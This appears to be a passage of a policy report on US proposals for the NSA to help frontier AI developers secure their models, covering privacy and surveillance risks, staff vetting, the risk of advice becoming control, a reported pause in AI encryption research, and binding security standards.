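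The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also restricts what regulators can do with shared information, but it covers only technical indicators and defensive measures. Australia's rule covers more kinds of information and has no expiry date, whereas Congress has repeatedly postponed the American act's expiry.

Australia's government can also intervene without a company's consent. *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022), an official handbook, explains the emergency powers in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. With a minister's authorisation, the government can order a company to hand over information or take a particular action. As a last resort, it can ask the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to work directly on the company's systems.

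The government can send in ASD only if an incident poses a serious risk to Australia's stability, defence or national security, and the company is unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. The government reports on its use of the emergency powers to Parliament's intelligence committee, and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security checks whether ASD acts lawfully.

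The Act lists data storage and processing as a sector, but not AI development. A commercial data centre might therefore qualify if it served the government or another critical infrastructure company as well as an AI developer. A site that a developer used only to train its own models probably wouldn't, even if the model weights there were a far more valuable target for foreign spies.

### What the comparison can and can't show

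These countries show that a spy agency can advise private companies as part of its routine work without a law requiring it to. Some of that advice was general guidance for AI developers, published well before section 6601. In November 2023, the British and American cyber agencies, ASD and other partners issued joint guidelines for companies that build AI systems. ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security* reported that the guidelines recommended access controls on models, data and training pipelines.

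Governments may need a mandate more for secret warnings, which intelligence officers have reasons to withhold. Britain, Canada and Australia do not require their agencies to warn a particular developer, so their experience does not show whether a mandate would help.

Congress could borrow the most from Canada's law. President Trump's June memorandum limits partnerships to "willing" companies, but its public text doesn't specify how a company agrees, what information the NSA can collect or when NSA staff must leave. Congress could fill many of these gaps by adopting Canada's written request requirement and one-year limit. Canada's emergency procedure suggests that such rules needn't stop an agency from acting quickly, though the law alone can't show how quickly CSE acts in practice.

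The comparison can't show that any of these agencies could stop a determined state from stealing a frontier developer's weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the most capable models come from a few companies in the United States and China. Smith says Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but its parent company is American. GCHQ, CSE and ASD therefore have much less opportunity than the NSA to learn what protecting a frontier developer involves.

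Governments of countries without frontier developers may also have different priorities. Woodward and Rogoyski mainly worry that these countries could lose access to foreign models, as happened in June 2026, when US export controls led a developer to withdraw two models worldwide. A country that depends on American models may reasonably put more effort into keeping that access, and into protecting its hospitals and power stations, than into guarding model weights that are mostly kept abroad.

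American developers' London offices may provide a better test. The NCSC can already advise those offices, and the companies could compare its help with what they get from the NSA at home.

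## Could protecting developers expose their users and staff to surveillance?

People tell AI models about their illnesses, debts and legal problems, and paste in their employers' documents. A large developer may hold such conversations from hundreds of millions of people. The civil liberties objection to a mandate is that a developer under attack may hand some of these conversations to the NSA as evidence, and that the NSA may then use them for spying as well as for defence.

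Protecting developers could expose their users and staff to surveillance even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose hackers break into a server that stores conversations, and the developer gives the NSA a complete copy of the server because that's the quickest way to find the hackers' software. The copy also contains two million chats, and an analyst searching it finds one in which a foreign official asks for help with a negotiating position. The defenders don't need that chat, but their colleagues who collect intelligence would want to read it.

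### Why critics are wary

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. The documents showed that the agency was getting foreign targets' emails and chats from Google, Microsoft and other American companies. That October The Washington Post reported that the NSA had also tapped the links between Google's data centres abroad, apparently without telling the company. Less than four years earlier, according to the Post, Google had been arranging for the agency to help it against Chinese hackers.

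In June 2015 The New York Times and ProPublica reported that the Justice Department had secretly let the NSA in 2012 search internet cables on American soil, without a warrant, for traffic tied to foreign governments' hacking. An agency that copies the data flowing to a hacker also copies whatever the hacker is stealing. If the hacker were taking users' chats from an AI developer, the NSA could get those chats even if the developer gave it nothing.

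Congress debated the 2015 sharing act with these stories in mind. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it "a surveillance bill by another name", and Apple opposed it too. Critics expected companies to share customers' data carelessly once the act protected them from lawsuits. Supporters answered that foreign hackers were already stealing Americans' data in bulk, so doing nothing also harmed privacy. The Senate passed its version 74 to 21, and the final act included some limits on what companies could share and what the government could do with the data.

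### Three flows of data

The risk to users depends on what information the agency and the developer share. It is lowest when the NSA only sends intelligence to the company, higher when the company sends back technical indicators, and highest when the company sends back what customers wrote.

A warning from the NSA that a certain server belongs to foreign hackers reveals nothing about the developer's users. Employees are most at risk from the NSA's warnings. If the NSA tells a developer that a foreign intelligence service has been trying to recruit one of its engineers, the company may take away her access or dismiss her. Section 701, the Senate's proposed intelligence-sharing pilot, would bar the company from sharing the intelligence outside the pilot without the NSA's permission, so she might never learn why or get a chance to correct a mistake.

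Technical indicators, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, are usually harmless to privacy. But an internet address may belong to a family whose computer hackers have taken over, and an account name may identify a real person. An agency that receives many such details over several years can also link them with data from other sources.

Customer content means users' questions, the model's answers and any files that users upload. One conversation can reveal more about a user than a year of their internet addresses does. A federal privacy law restricts what communications and computing companies can voluntarily give the government, and customers can sue over improper disclosures. But the law lets a company disclose what it needs to in order to protect its rights or property. A developer could plausibly use that exception to give the government the queries of a user it suspects of distillation,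 which means training another model on its model's answers.

AI companies may find it unusually hard to separate threat indicators from user content. Evidence of ordinary hacking is mostly code and addresses, which a company can separate from its customers' messages. In a distillation campaign, the messages may be the evidence, such as thousands of similar requests for worked solutions. A developer could often describe the pattern without sending examples, but an analyst checking the description would ask for them.

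### Reports about what users do

Section 701 of the bill now before the U.S. Congress also covers more than attacks on developers. Its definition of "threat information" begins with foreign adversaries' use of American AI products for influence campaigns, hacking, weapons or surveillance. A developer usually learns of such misuse by examining its users' requests.

Suppose a user asks a model, in Persian, for fifty social media posts about an American election. He might work for the Iranian government, or he might be an Iranian-American who dislikes a candidate. The definition covers only efforts by foreign adversary countries, but the company has to guess whether he is working for one, and it may have little evidence except his language and political opinions.

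Even a very accurate automatic filter would flag mostly innocent people, because so few users work for foreign states. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are foreign agents, and its filter flags 90 per cent of the agents and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 900 agents and about 100,000 innocent users, so more than 99 per cent of the flagged users will be innocent. If human investigators then cleared 99 per cent of the innocent users and none of the agents, the company would still report about 1,000 innocent people along with the 900 agents.

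Companies can do better by starting from firmer evidence, such as an account's use of a server that belongs to known hackers. Intelligence from the NSA could protect privacy, because a developer that knows which server to look for has less need to read people's conversations. The pilot would also be voluntary, and section 701 would not require a developer to scan its users or report them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee wants a similar exchange between AI companies and the FBI's counterintelligence division. In its report, the committee tells the FBI to seek information on a voluntary basis and "consistent with applicable laws", but the subjects also include foreign misuse of AI products. A mistaken report to the FBI could have more serious consequences for an American user than one to the NSA, because the FBI can investigate and arrest people in the United States.

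### Section 701's safeguards

The NSA's Director would have to consult the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence, while planning and coordinating the pilot. An officer who saw the plans early could suggest, for example, that companies delete names before submitting anything. But the NSA's Director could ignore the advice, and section 701 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The officer is also not independent, because the Director of National Intelligence appoints and supervises them.

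A second clause stops the NSA from citing section 701 as a new power to spy on United States persons (mainly citizens, permanent residents and American companies). But it leaves every existing power in place, gives foreign users no protection, and doesn't say what the agency may do with information that a company volunteers.

The same bill is much stricter with the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office. Section 506 would prohibit that office from collecting any intelligence or information on US persons, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. A ban that strict wouldn't work for the pilot, since an American developer is itself a US person. But Congress could still forbid the NSA from seeking or keeping the contents of Americans' conversations unless they were necessary to stop an attack.

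The third safeguard protects companies more than users. Section 701 would exempt whatever a company submits from federal, state and local public-records laws, and officials would have no discretion to release it. This is sensible for a list of unrepaired flaws, and it would also stop journalists or neighbours from using those laws to obtain a user's conversations. However, users couldn't use them to find out whether a developer had given their conversations to an intelligence agency.

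The NSA would also have to assess in its report to Congress whether the pilot's privacy safeguards were adequate. The report must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. It would come near the end of the three-year pilot, too late to protect anyone whose data the agency had already mishandled.

### What limits the government's own use?

A clause in Section 701 limits the use of shared "intelligence" to countering malicious foreign activity. But the bill treats "threat information" as something separate, and a company's report about its users is most naturally threat information. A lawyer could argue that the report becomes intelligence once the NSA has it, since the clause doesn't specify whose use it limits. Congress could settle the matter by adding "and threat information" to the clause.

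The 2015 sharing act is clearer. Its rule on removing personal information is weak because it covers only what a company knows to be unrelated to the threat, and a company that hasn't looked carefully may not know what the file contains. But the act limits federal agencies to using the indicator for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, preventing death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting crimes such as identity fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

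Critics thought in 2015, with some reason, that this list went well beyond defence. The act also doesn't stop indicators from reaching the NSA. Homeland Security receives them first but passes them on to other departments, including the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. Still, an inspector can check whether indicators were used only for the permitted purposes, which don't include general intelligence collection.

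| | 2015 sharing act | Section 701 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may submit | Technical indicators and defensive measures | Threat information, including observations about misuse of AI products |
| Personal information | Companies must remove what they know is unrelated to the threat | No rule on removal |
| Government use | Limited to listed purposes | No clear limit on companies' submissions |
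| Privacy review | The Attorney General and Homeland Security must issue privacy guidelines | The NSA must consult a civil liberties officer |
| Public-records laws | Submissions are exempt | Submissions are exempt |

Both sets of rules could apply to the same submission. If a developer sent the NSA a hacker's address in a way that the 2015 act authorises, the act would limit how the agency used it. A user's conversation about propaganda would often fall outside the act, because it isn't a technical sign of an attack. If Congress let the act expire, its limits would still protect information that companies had already shared, but not what they shared afterwards.

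The NSA would face some restrictions even without either law. A 1981 presidential order and Defense Department rules limit how military intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans. The agencies can often keep this information for up to five years while they decide whether they need it. These rules matter in practice, but the executive branch wrote them and can change them. They also give a developer's foreign users much less protection.

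The simplest fix would be to copy the 2015 act's removal rule and list of purposes into section 701 and add a short deadline for deleting customer content. This would barely hinder the defenders, because engineers looking for malicious software or a pattern of automated requests rarely need to know who the other users are.

### Section 702 surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which is unrelated to section 702 of S. 4615, lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States and compel American providers to hand over the targets' communications. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time but doesn't approve each target. Section 702 was the legal basis for the collection from Google and Microsoft that Snowden revealed.

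The definition of a provider includes companies that offer data storage or processing to the public over a network, which describes a chatbot business fairly well. In 2024 Congress extended the definition to many other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. No published court ruling appears to have settled whether an AI developer counts, but a foreign user would be unwise to assume that it doesn't. The government might also be able to get the same data from the cloud company whose servers the developer rents.

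Section 701's promise of no new collection authority would leave this power untouched, and voluntary sharing could help the NSA find people to use it on. Suppose a developer tells the NSA that an account in another country has been using its model to write malicious software, and sends only the account name. The NSA could then target the account's owner and, if the developer counts as a provider, order it to hand over the owner's conversations. This might be an excellent use of the law against a real hacker, but it also means that a company that volunteers only technical indicators can still end up supplying content.

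Americans' messages get into the database when they write to a foreign target. This may happen less with chatbots than with email, because the other party is usually a model. But the target might paste an American colleague's email into a chat or share a workspace with her. Agencies can then search the collected data for an American by name, and critics want to require a warrant for these searches. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that federal courts have disagreed on whether a warrant is needed: a 2019 appeals court opinion and a 2024 district court ruling supported the argument for one, while the surveillance court rejected it.

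Protecting companies from hackers has already led to many of these searches. The government reported that the FBI made up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in the year to November 2021. About 1.9 million of the search terms related to possible victims of foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure. The FBI's totals have fallen steeply since then, but an agency trying to protect a frontier developer might likewise search for information about thousands of its employees, and find an engineer's messages to her family abroad.

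One answer is to let employees consent to searches for their names, and proposals for a warrant rule have often made an exception for consent. Their consent would have to be voluntary, because an engineer may feel she can't refuse when her employer asks. The authorities could also search for malicious software instead of people's names, which would still reveal many attacks.

Surveillance under Section 702 can continue even though the law has lapsed. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the automatic repeal took effect on 12 June 2026, but existing orders remain valid until they expire. Providers must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the orders run until 17 March 2027.

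Congress had been moving towards extending the law for three years when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Democrats refused to renew the law because they feared Pulte would use surveillance data against the president's opponents. Although Pulte held the post only briefly, the episode is a good argument for putting limits on data in the statute, since the civil liberties officer in section 701 would answer to whoever is director.

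In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's Director asked Congress to restore section 702. As of 18 November, nobody had decided whether the renewal would go into the yearly defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress could restore the law unchanged or add a warrant rule. One bill, S. 3893, would also narrow the definition of a provider, which could determine whether it covers AI companies. If Congress does nothing, after March the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

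If section 702 lapsed, developers could get fewer warnings, because the NSA also uses it to follow foreign hackers. In 2023 US officials credited section 702 with helping to identify the hacker behind the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which had disrupted fuel supplies in 2021. They chose that example because it supported renewal, but it is a plausible use of the law. Getting individual court orders would be slower, and the NSA might not know enough about a new hacking group to justify one.

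The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants section 702 to stay expired until Congress requires a warrant for searches about Americans. It argues that the potential for abuse isn't limited to one official or administration. Supporters of the programme point to the 56 changes Congress made in 2024, but they and the critics disagree about what the resulting numbers show, CyberScoop reported.

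EFF's argument for firm limits was about section 702, but it also applies to section 701. Wyden, who leads the campaign for a warrant, voted against S. 4615 and wrote a long dissent attacking the bill's cuts to oversight and its new counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department. He didn't mention the AI pilot, but that doesn't mean he endorses it. He also objected to secret activities in the classified annex, which the public can't assess.

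### Vetting staff

Employees may face more direct scrutiny than users. President Trump's June memorandum lets agencies help companies vet their staff, which is also a priority for Gekker and colleagues. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants faster clearances, which serve a different purpose from checking everyone who handles model weights, but either could make an engineer's job depend on her answers to an intelligence officer.

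The usual security clearance form asks about relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment. Investigators may interview former neighbours and spouses. The applicant consents, but consent means less if refusing would bar her from working at any leading developer.

Vetting would fall hardest on foreign-born researchers, and American AI depends heavily on them. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A developer that gave its most important work only to people with security clearances would exclude many foreign-born researchers, because non-citizens normally can't get a clearance.

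Federal law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but it makes an exception for jobs that carry a national security requirement under a statute or presidential order. Formal vetting rules could therefore allow some exclusions that are now illegal. Suspicion can also drive people away without any formal exclusion. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Several of its cases against academics failed, and the department ended it in 2022 after complaints of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72 per cent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. That figure may be too high, because worried scientists may have been more likely to reply. But if even a few of the best left for China, the United States would lose their knowledge without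 any theft.

But insiders are a main route for theft. The clearest case is Leon Ding, a trusted Google engineer who didn't need to break in. A foreign government can also threaten an employee's parents, so a developer has a fair reason to ask about close ties abroad. If it doesn't ask, an employee with such ties could be left without help when a foreign intelligence service approaches her.

But a background check at hiring might not have stopped Ding. Google hired him in 2019, and prosecutors said he began copying files in 2022. Snowden held a top secret clearance when he copied the NSA's documents. Logging unusual downloads and requiring two people to approve access to model weights would cover every employee, whatever their nationality, and could catch someone whose loyalties changed after the background check. Vetting makes most sense as an addition to those controls, for the few people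 who could copy the weights or the most valuable training methods. Vetters should consider the particular pressures on a person rather than treat nationality as decisive, and the person should be able to appeal.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's proposal on voice screening deserves more caution. The committee's report encourages intelligence agencies to evaluate "voice-based risk assessment tools" for screening staff, contractors and vendors with access to sensitive programmes. A developer's employees could be included if their company worked with an agency. The committee concedes that such technologies may not suit every agency. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found little or no scientific basis for using voice stress to detect lies. Newer tools may be better, but an engineer shouldn't lose her job over a result that might reflect nerves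 or the difficulty of speaking a third language.

The committee also directs Congress's auditors to examine how intelligence agencies help vet Chinese nationals who apply for student and research visas. The audit is mainly meant to protect universities, but many developers recruit from the same graduate programmes. It could show whether the checks find real spies or mostly delay ordinary students, provided the auditors count both.

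Vetting also creates files that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A spy could use similar files on AI researchers, listing their debts and their relatives' addresses, to decide whom to approach and how.

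## Could help from an intelligence agency turn into control?

Developers worry about what the government might want in return for its help under a mandate. The government buys their products, controls what they can export and decides which of their staff can hold security clearances. Advice from the NSA may therefore not feel optional, even if the agency itself has few of these powers.

This worry has some history. In court papers that became public in 2007, Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the phone company Qwest, alleged that the NSA had denied Qwest a lucrative contract because he refused to join a programme he considered illegal. Nacchio was fighting insider trading charges at the time, and a jury convicted him. No court established whether his allegation was true. Much of the evidence was secret, so another company would also struggle to prove such a claim.

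### From advice to a condition of doing business

Suppose the NSA publishes guidance recommending that two people approve any access to model weights. A developer can ignore it at first. Then its insurer and largest customers start asking whether it follows the guidance, and its lawyers warn that ignoring official advice would look bad in court after a theft. Finally, the Defense Department writes the guidance into its contracts. Any developer that wants to sell to the department now has to comply, even though Congress hasn't passed a new law.

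Each of these steps has happened in other industries. For years, the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees security for pipelines as well as airports, published voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipeline operators. Three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021, it ordered operators to compare their practices with the guidelines and report any gaps. A second order that July required specific protections.

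The Defense Department has done something similar through contracts. In 2015 NIST published security requirements for contractors' computers, and the department made its contractors follow them by the end of 2017. In November 2025 it began phasing in a rule that makes companies show they comply before they can win a contract. But NIST had written the requirements for agencies to use in contracts, so contractors had reason to expect them.

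Voluntary arrangements can also stay voluntary. In 1981, a group of academics formed at the NSA's request recommended that cryptographers send the agency their papers for review before publication. Some cryptographers did for several years, and the government never made it compulsory.

The NSA's guidance under section 6601 has no such history yet, and the agency doesn't appear to have released it publicly. But in June 2026 a frontier developer had to withdraw two models worldwide after the government used its export powers against it, and other developers will remember that when an official asks them for a favour.

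### The pause in encryption research

In the main recent case, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research and use it to break encryption itself.

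Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story that relied on two anonymous sources, added that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's cryptography research had more or less stopped in November. The NSA had also shown the companies proposals for longer-term rules:

- US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
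- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking discovery

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed part of the story in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The statement doesn't mention a request to pause, but it cites a leading cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

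According to Lotz, the NSA said on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It described its work with the companies as defence against foreign spies. DiMolfetta noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The denial and the reports could both be accurate, because companies can pause research in one field without slowing the rest of their work.

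VandeHei said it was unclear whether every company had complied, although Reuters' sources said all three had. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", but didn't name the models or the legal authority for the decisions.

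The pause doesn't prove that the government forced anyone. The companies had good reasons of their own to keep such discoveries quiet, and VandeHei doesn't mention any threat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how this work proceeds and who sees the results. VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". On 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA also urged a quick move to newer encryption. That counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own spying.

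An outsider can't tell a willing company from one that was afraid to refuse. An agency's private request also has none of the protections of a formal regulation, which would normally require a published draft and a period for public comment, and which companies could challenge in court.

The pause also had drawbacks. The companies stopped their cryptography work just as engineers needed to understand the newly found weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months. Comparing that loss with some estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones exaggerates the damage, because those estimates refer to the models' general abilities and the pause covered only cryptography. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

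Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading members of the industry and independent experts thought controls on AI encryption research would harm national security. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," so foreign companies would do the work that Americans couldn't.

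In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argued that limits on finding flaws would leave Americans more exposed to attack. He pointed to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 proposal for encryption hardware whose keys government agencies would hold. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design, and the Clinton administration eventually abandoned the chip.

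Users may already be affected. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) described limits, announced by Anthropic on 8 December, that stop customers from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company expected the limits to affect fewer than six in 100,000 sessions on its Opus models, but admitted that they might block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. The people affected could include a large share of the researchers who work on making encryption safer. The limits resemble one of the NSA's reported proposals, though Anthropic may well have chosen them itself.

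This episode is relevant to a mandate because officials feared Chinese theft. An agency that must prevent theft has a reason to want companies to delay valuable discoveries until they can guard them. Congress would blame the agency if China stole a discovery, but few people would notice if researchers never made it. Congress could weaken this incentive by defining the duty as helping companies protect the work they choose to do. Better security at the companies would also give officials less reason to ask for a pause.

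### A government-run facility

H.R. 3919, a 2025 House bill, would have required the NSA to write an AI Security Playbook. The NSA would have had to identify which levels of security, "if any", would require substantial government involvement in "the development or oversight" of highly advanced AI. "Oversight" could include supervising what a company builds as well as helping to protect it.

The NSA would then have analysed how the government could achieve those levels. The analysis had to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI "in a highly secure governmental environment", including how the project would protect model weights, vet staff, control access, catch spies and respond to emergencies. The bill didn't specify whether government employees or companies would build the models there.

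Security is the main argument for such a facility. Government sites already have guards, cleared staff and networks with no outside connection. RAND's researchers thought that defending against a state's top-priority operation would probably require help from the national security agencies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a larger version, in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at heavily secured sites. It argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to a few technology companies or to rival national projects. The joint program would start with a pilot project and eventually absorb the remaining efforts.

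In *AI safety can't wait* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that technology was moving faster than society's ability to keep the public safe. According to IANS's *Dangerous AI systems should not be left in private hands* (2026), he wants the government to consider barring private companies from possessing particularly dangerous models, such as ones that could attack encryption. Grubbs adds that, under Smith's proposal, government institutions and national laboratories might have sole use of such abilities. Microsoft sells a lot of computing to the government, so it could profit if the government did more AI work.

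Moving only the dangerous abilities would be difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and a model good enough at mathematics to find such weaknesses may also be good at designing medicines or writing software. The government would have to take over the whole model or let the company keep a version that reliably couldn't do the dangerous work. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee that a model can't do such work.

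A single facility would also put many secrets in one place. Material in government custody can still be stolen, as Snowden's leaks and the 2015 theft of personnel files showed. In November 2026 Nextgov/FCW reported that hackers had got into an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A classified site would be far better protected than that system, but a spy who got in could take several developers' work at once.

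The cost would depend on what the government did there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that the largest training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips, 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A site for testing finished models would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't protect them during training.

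If all frontier development moved to a secure government site, many of the best researchers couldn't get clearances to work there, and outsiders would find it harder to learn about accidents or misuse. A government that ran the only copy of a very capable model could also use it for surveillance, and no company would be in a position to object. For now, it seems more sensible to offer developers a secure site for only a few of their most sensitive projects. A small trial would also show whether government security is as good in practice as its supporters expect.

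The bill would only have required a description of the facility. It also stated that nothing in the paragraph on security levels should "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action". This clause didn't cover the next paragraph, which dealt with the facility, but that probably wouldn't have mattered much, since asking an agency to describe a project doesn't give it the power to carry it out.

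A more serious weakness was that the clause wouldn't have stopped other agencies from using their existing powers to act on the NSA's conclusions. For example, if the NSA had written that certain models needed government-level security, the Defense Department could have required that security in its contracts.

### How far would the written protections bind?

Section 6601 and section 701, the Senate's proposed pilot for sharing intelligence, contain several clauses meant to keep help from becoming control. The table shows what each clause would prevent and what it would leave possible.

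| Protection | What it would stop | What it would leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collaboration (section 6601) | The NSA using its guidance work to make companies cooperate | Pressure from agencies with other powers |
| Ban on setting standards (section 701) | The pilot issuing standards, requirements or best practices for developing or deploying AI | NSA guidance under section 6601, and security rules for companies that receive secrets |
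| No favoured firms (section 701) | The Director choosing participants to give one an advantage | Another official preferring a company because it had joined |
| No exclusion for views (section 701) | The Director turning away a company because of its politics or its employees' politics | Leaving out companies with no defence or intelligence customers |

Nothing in section 701 would compel a company to join the pilot, though the word "voluntary" doesn't appear in it. The bigger problem is that the section wouldn't forbid anyone from making participation a condition of something else. For example, a Pentagon official could decide to buy only from developers in the pilot, on the reasonable ground that they get better warnings. The rule against favouring firms covers how the NSA's Director selects participants, so it might not apply to that official.

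The ban on setting standards has a similar gap. The Director could admit companies partly on the maturity of their cybersecurity. If the Director decided that "mature" meant following the NSA's own guidance against theft, a developer would have to follow that otherwise voluntary guidance to receive warnings. The Director could argue that this is a condition for handling secrets and doesn't govern how anyone develops AI. The bill would also require the NSA to write rules on storing and passing on intelligence, with audits to check compliance. Some rules are necessary because a careless company could expose a source, but they would also give the NSA a reason to inspect the company.

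The rule on political views would be hardest to apply to a developer that refused to let the military use its models for surveillance. That refusal might count as a viewpoint the rule protects. But if the developer lost its government contracts as a result, it would no longer meet the pilot's definition of an eligible company, so the rule wouldn't protect it.

Section 701 also wouldn't "establish commercial, competition, or technology policy outside the purview of the intelligence community". The last seven words weaken this limit considerably, since the NSA could argue that protecting AI from foreign spies is within its purview.

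A company that thought the NSA had broken these rules would have no complaints procedure under section 701. It might be able to sue under general administrative law, but the government could argue that the evidence was secret, and few companies want to sue a government that is also their customer. The protections would mostly work by giving officials and congressional committees a text to cite.

Congress could strengthen the safeguards against control with two short additions. One would forbid any agency to make a contract, licence or clearance conditional on joining the pilot or following the NSA's voluntary guidance. The other would require any request to pause research to be in writing and to state its legal basis and whether the company may refuse. Officials could still make an urgent request by telephone and send the written version the next day.

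### The case for binding standards

Other critics think the government is asking too little of companies. Voluntary guidance is most useful to companies that already take security seriously, but foreign spies can target those that don't.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three developers have equally capable models. In a given year, a foreign service has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each of the first two and a 40 per cent chance of stealing them from the third. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it steals at least one model is about 46 per cent. If the two careful developers accept NSA advice and halve their risk, that chance falls only to 43 per cent. If a law instead makes the third developer cut its risk to 10 per cent, it falls to 19 per cent. One weak developer can therefore undo much of the benefit of the others' spending on security.

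Competition makes voluntary security harder. A developer that delays a release by two months to protect its weights may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A rule for everyone would remove most of that disadvantage. Sataua (2026) reported in *Microsoft's president compares AI's most dangerous capabilities to nuclear power* that Smith believes even the most safety-conscious companies are racing ahead for fear of falling behind. Smith wants Congress to require government evaluations of frontier models. To address theft, those evaluations would also have to cover the developer's security, because testing what a model can do doesn't show how easily someone could steal it.

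*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that governments could enforce security rules by preventing companies that refuse to comply from buying large numbers of the most advanced chips. No company can train a frontier model without these chips, so a dispute about security could end a developer's business.

Binding rules can also be badly designed. Pipeline companies complained that the government's July 2021 order required specific technical measures that didn't suit their equipment. A year later, the Transportation Security Administration replaced much of it with goals that each operator could meet in its own way. AI changes faster than pipelines, so a rule that names a particular encryption product or chip design could soon be out of date. No frontier developer can yet protect itself against a state's top-priority operation, so if Congress required that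 now, all of them would be breaking the law.

A better rule would set a required result and let independent testers check it. For example, developers could have one year to build defences that would probably stop criminal gangs, and three years to build ones that would probably stop routine state operations. These deadlines roughly match Gekker and colleagues' estimates of what private investment could achieve.

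The NSA should help write such a standard but shouldn't enforce it. A developer that found an intruder would hesitate to call an agency that could fine it for letting the intruder in. Australia passed its 2024 law on the use of incident reports partly because companies had become less open. A civilian regulator could enforce the standard while the NSA used companies' reports only for defence, though the regulator would need its own technical staff. Combining binding standards with voluntary help looks better than relying on either alone.

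### Costs for smaller firms

Much of the cost of security doesn't depend on a company's size. If secure rooms, staff checks and a separate network cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. A rule that ignored this could help the largest developers more by weakening their smaller competitors than by protecting them from spies.

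One answer is to apply the strict rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Only five to ten of the world's biggest companies would then need close attention, and compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development.

But a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, then two years from now a new model could match one that took 10²⁶ calculations with only an eighth as many, and the rule wouldn't cover it. The usual plan is to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. That would limit the burden on small firms, but it would exempt even more models that are just as dangerous as before. A threshold would also miss a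 start-up with a valuable training method and few chips. Such companies may benefit more from free services, like those the NSA offers military contractors, than from an obligation they can't afford.

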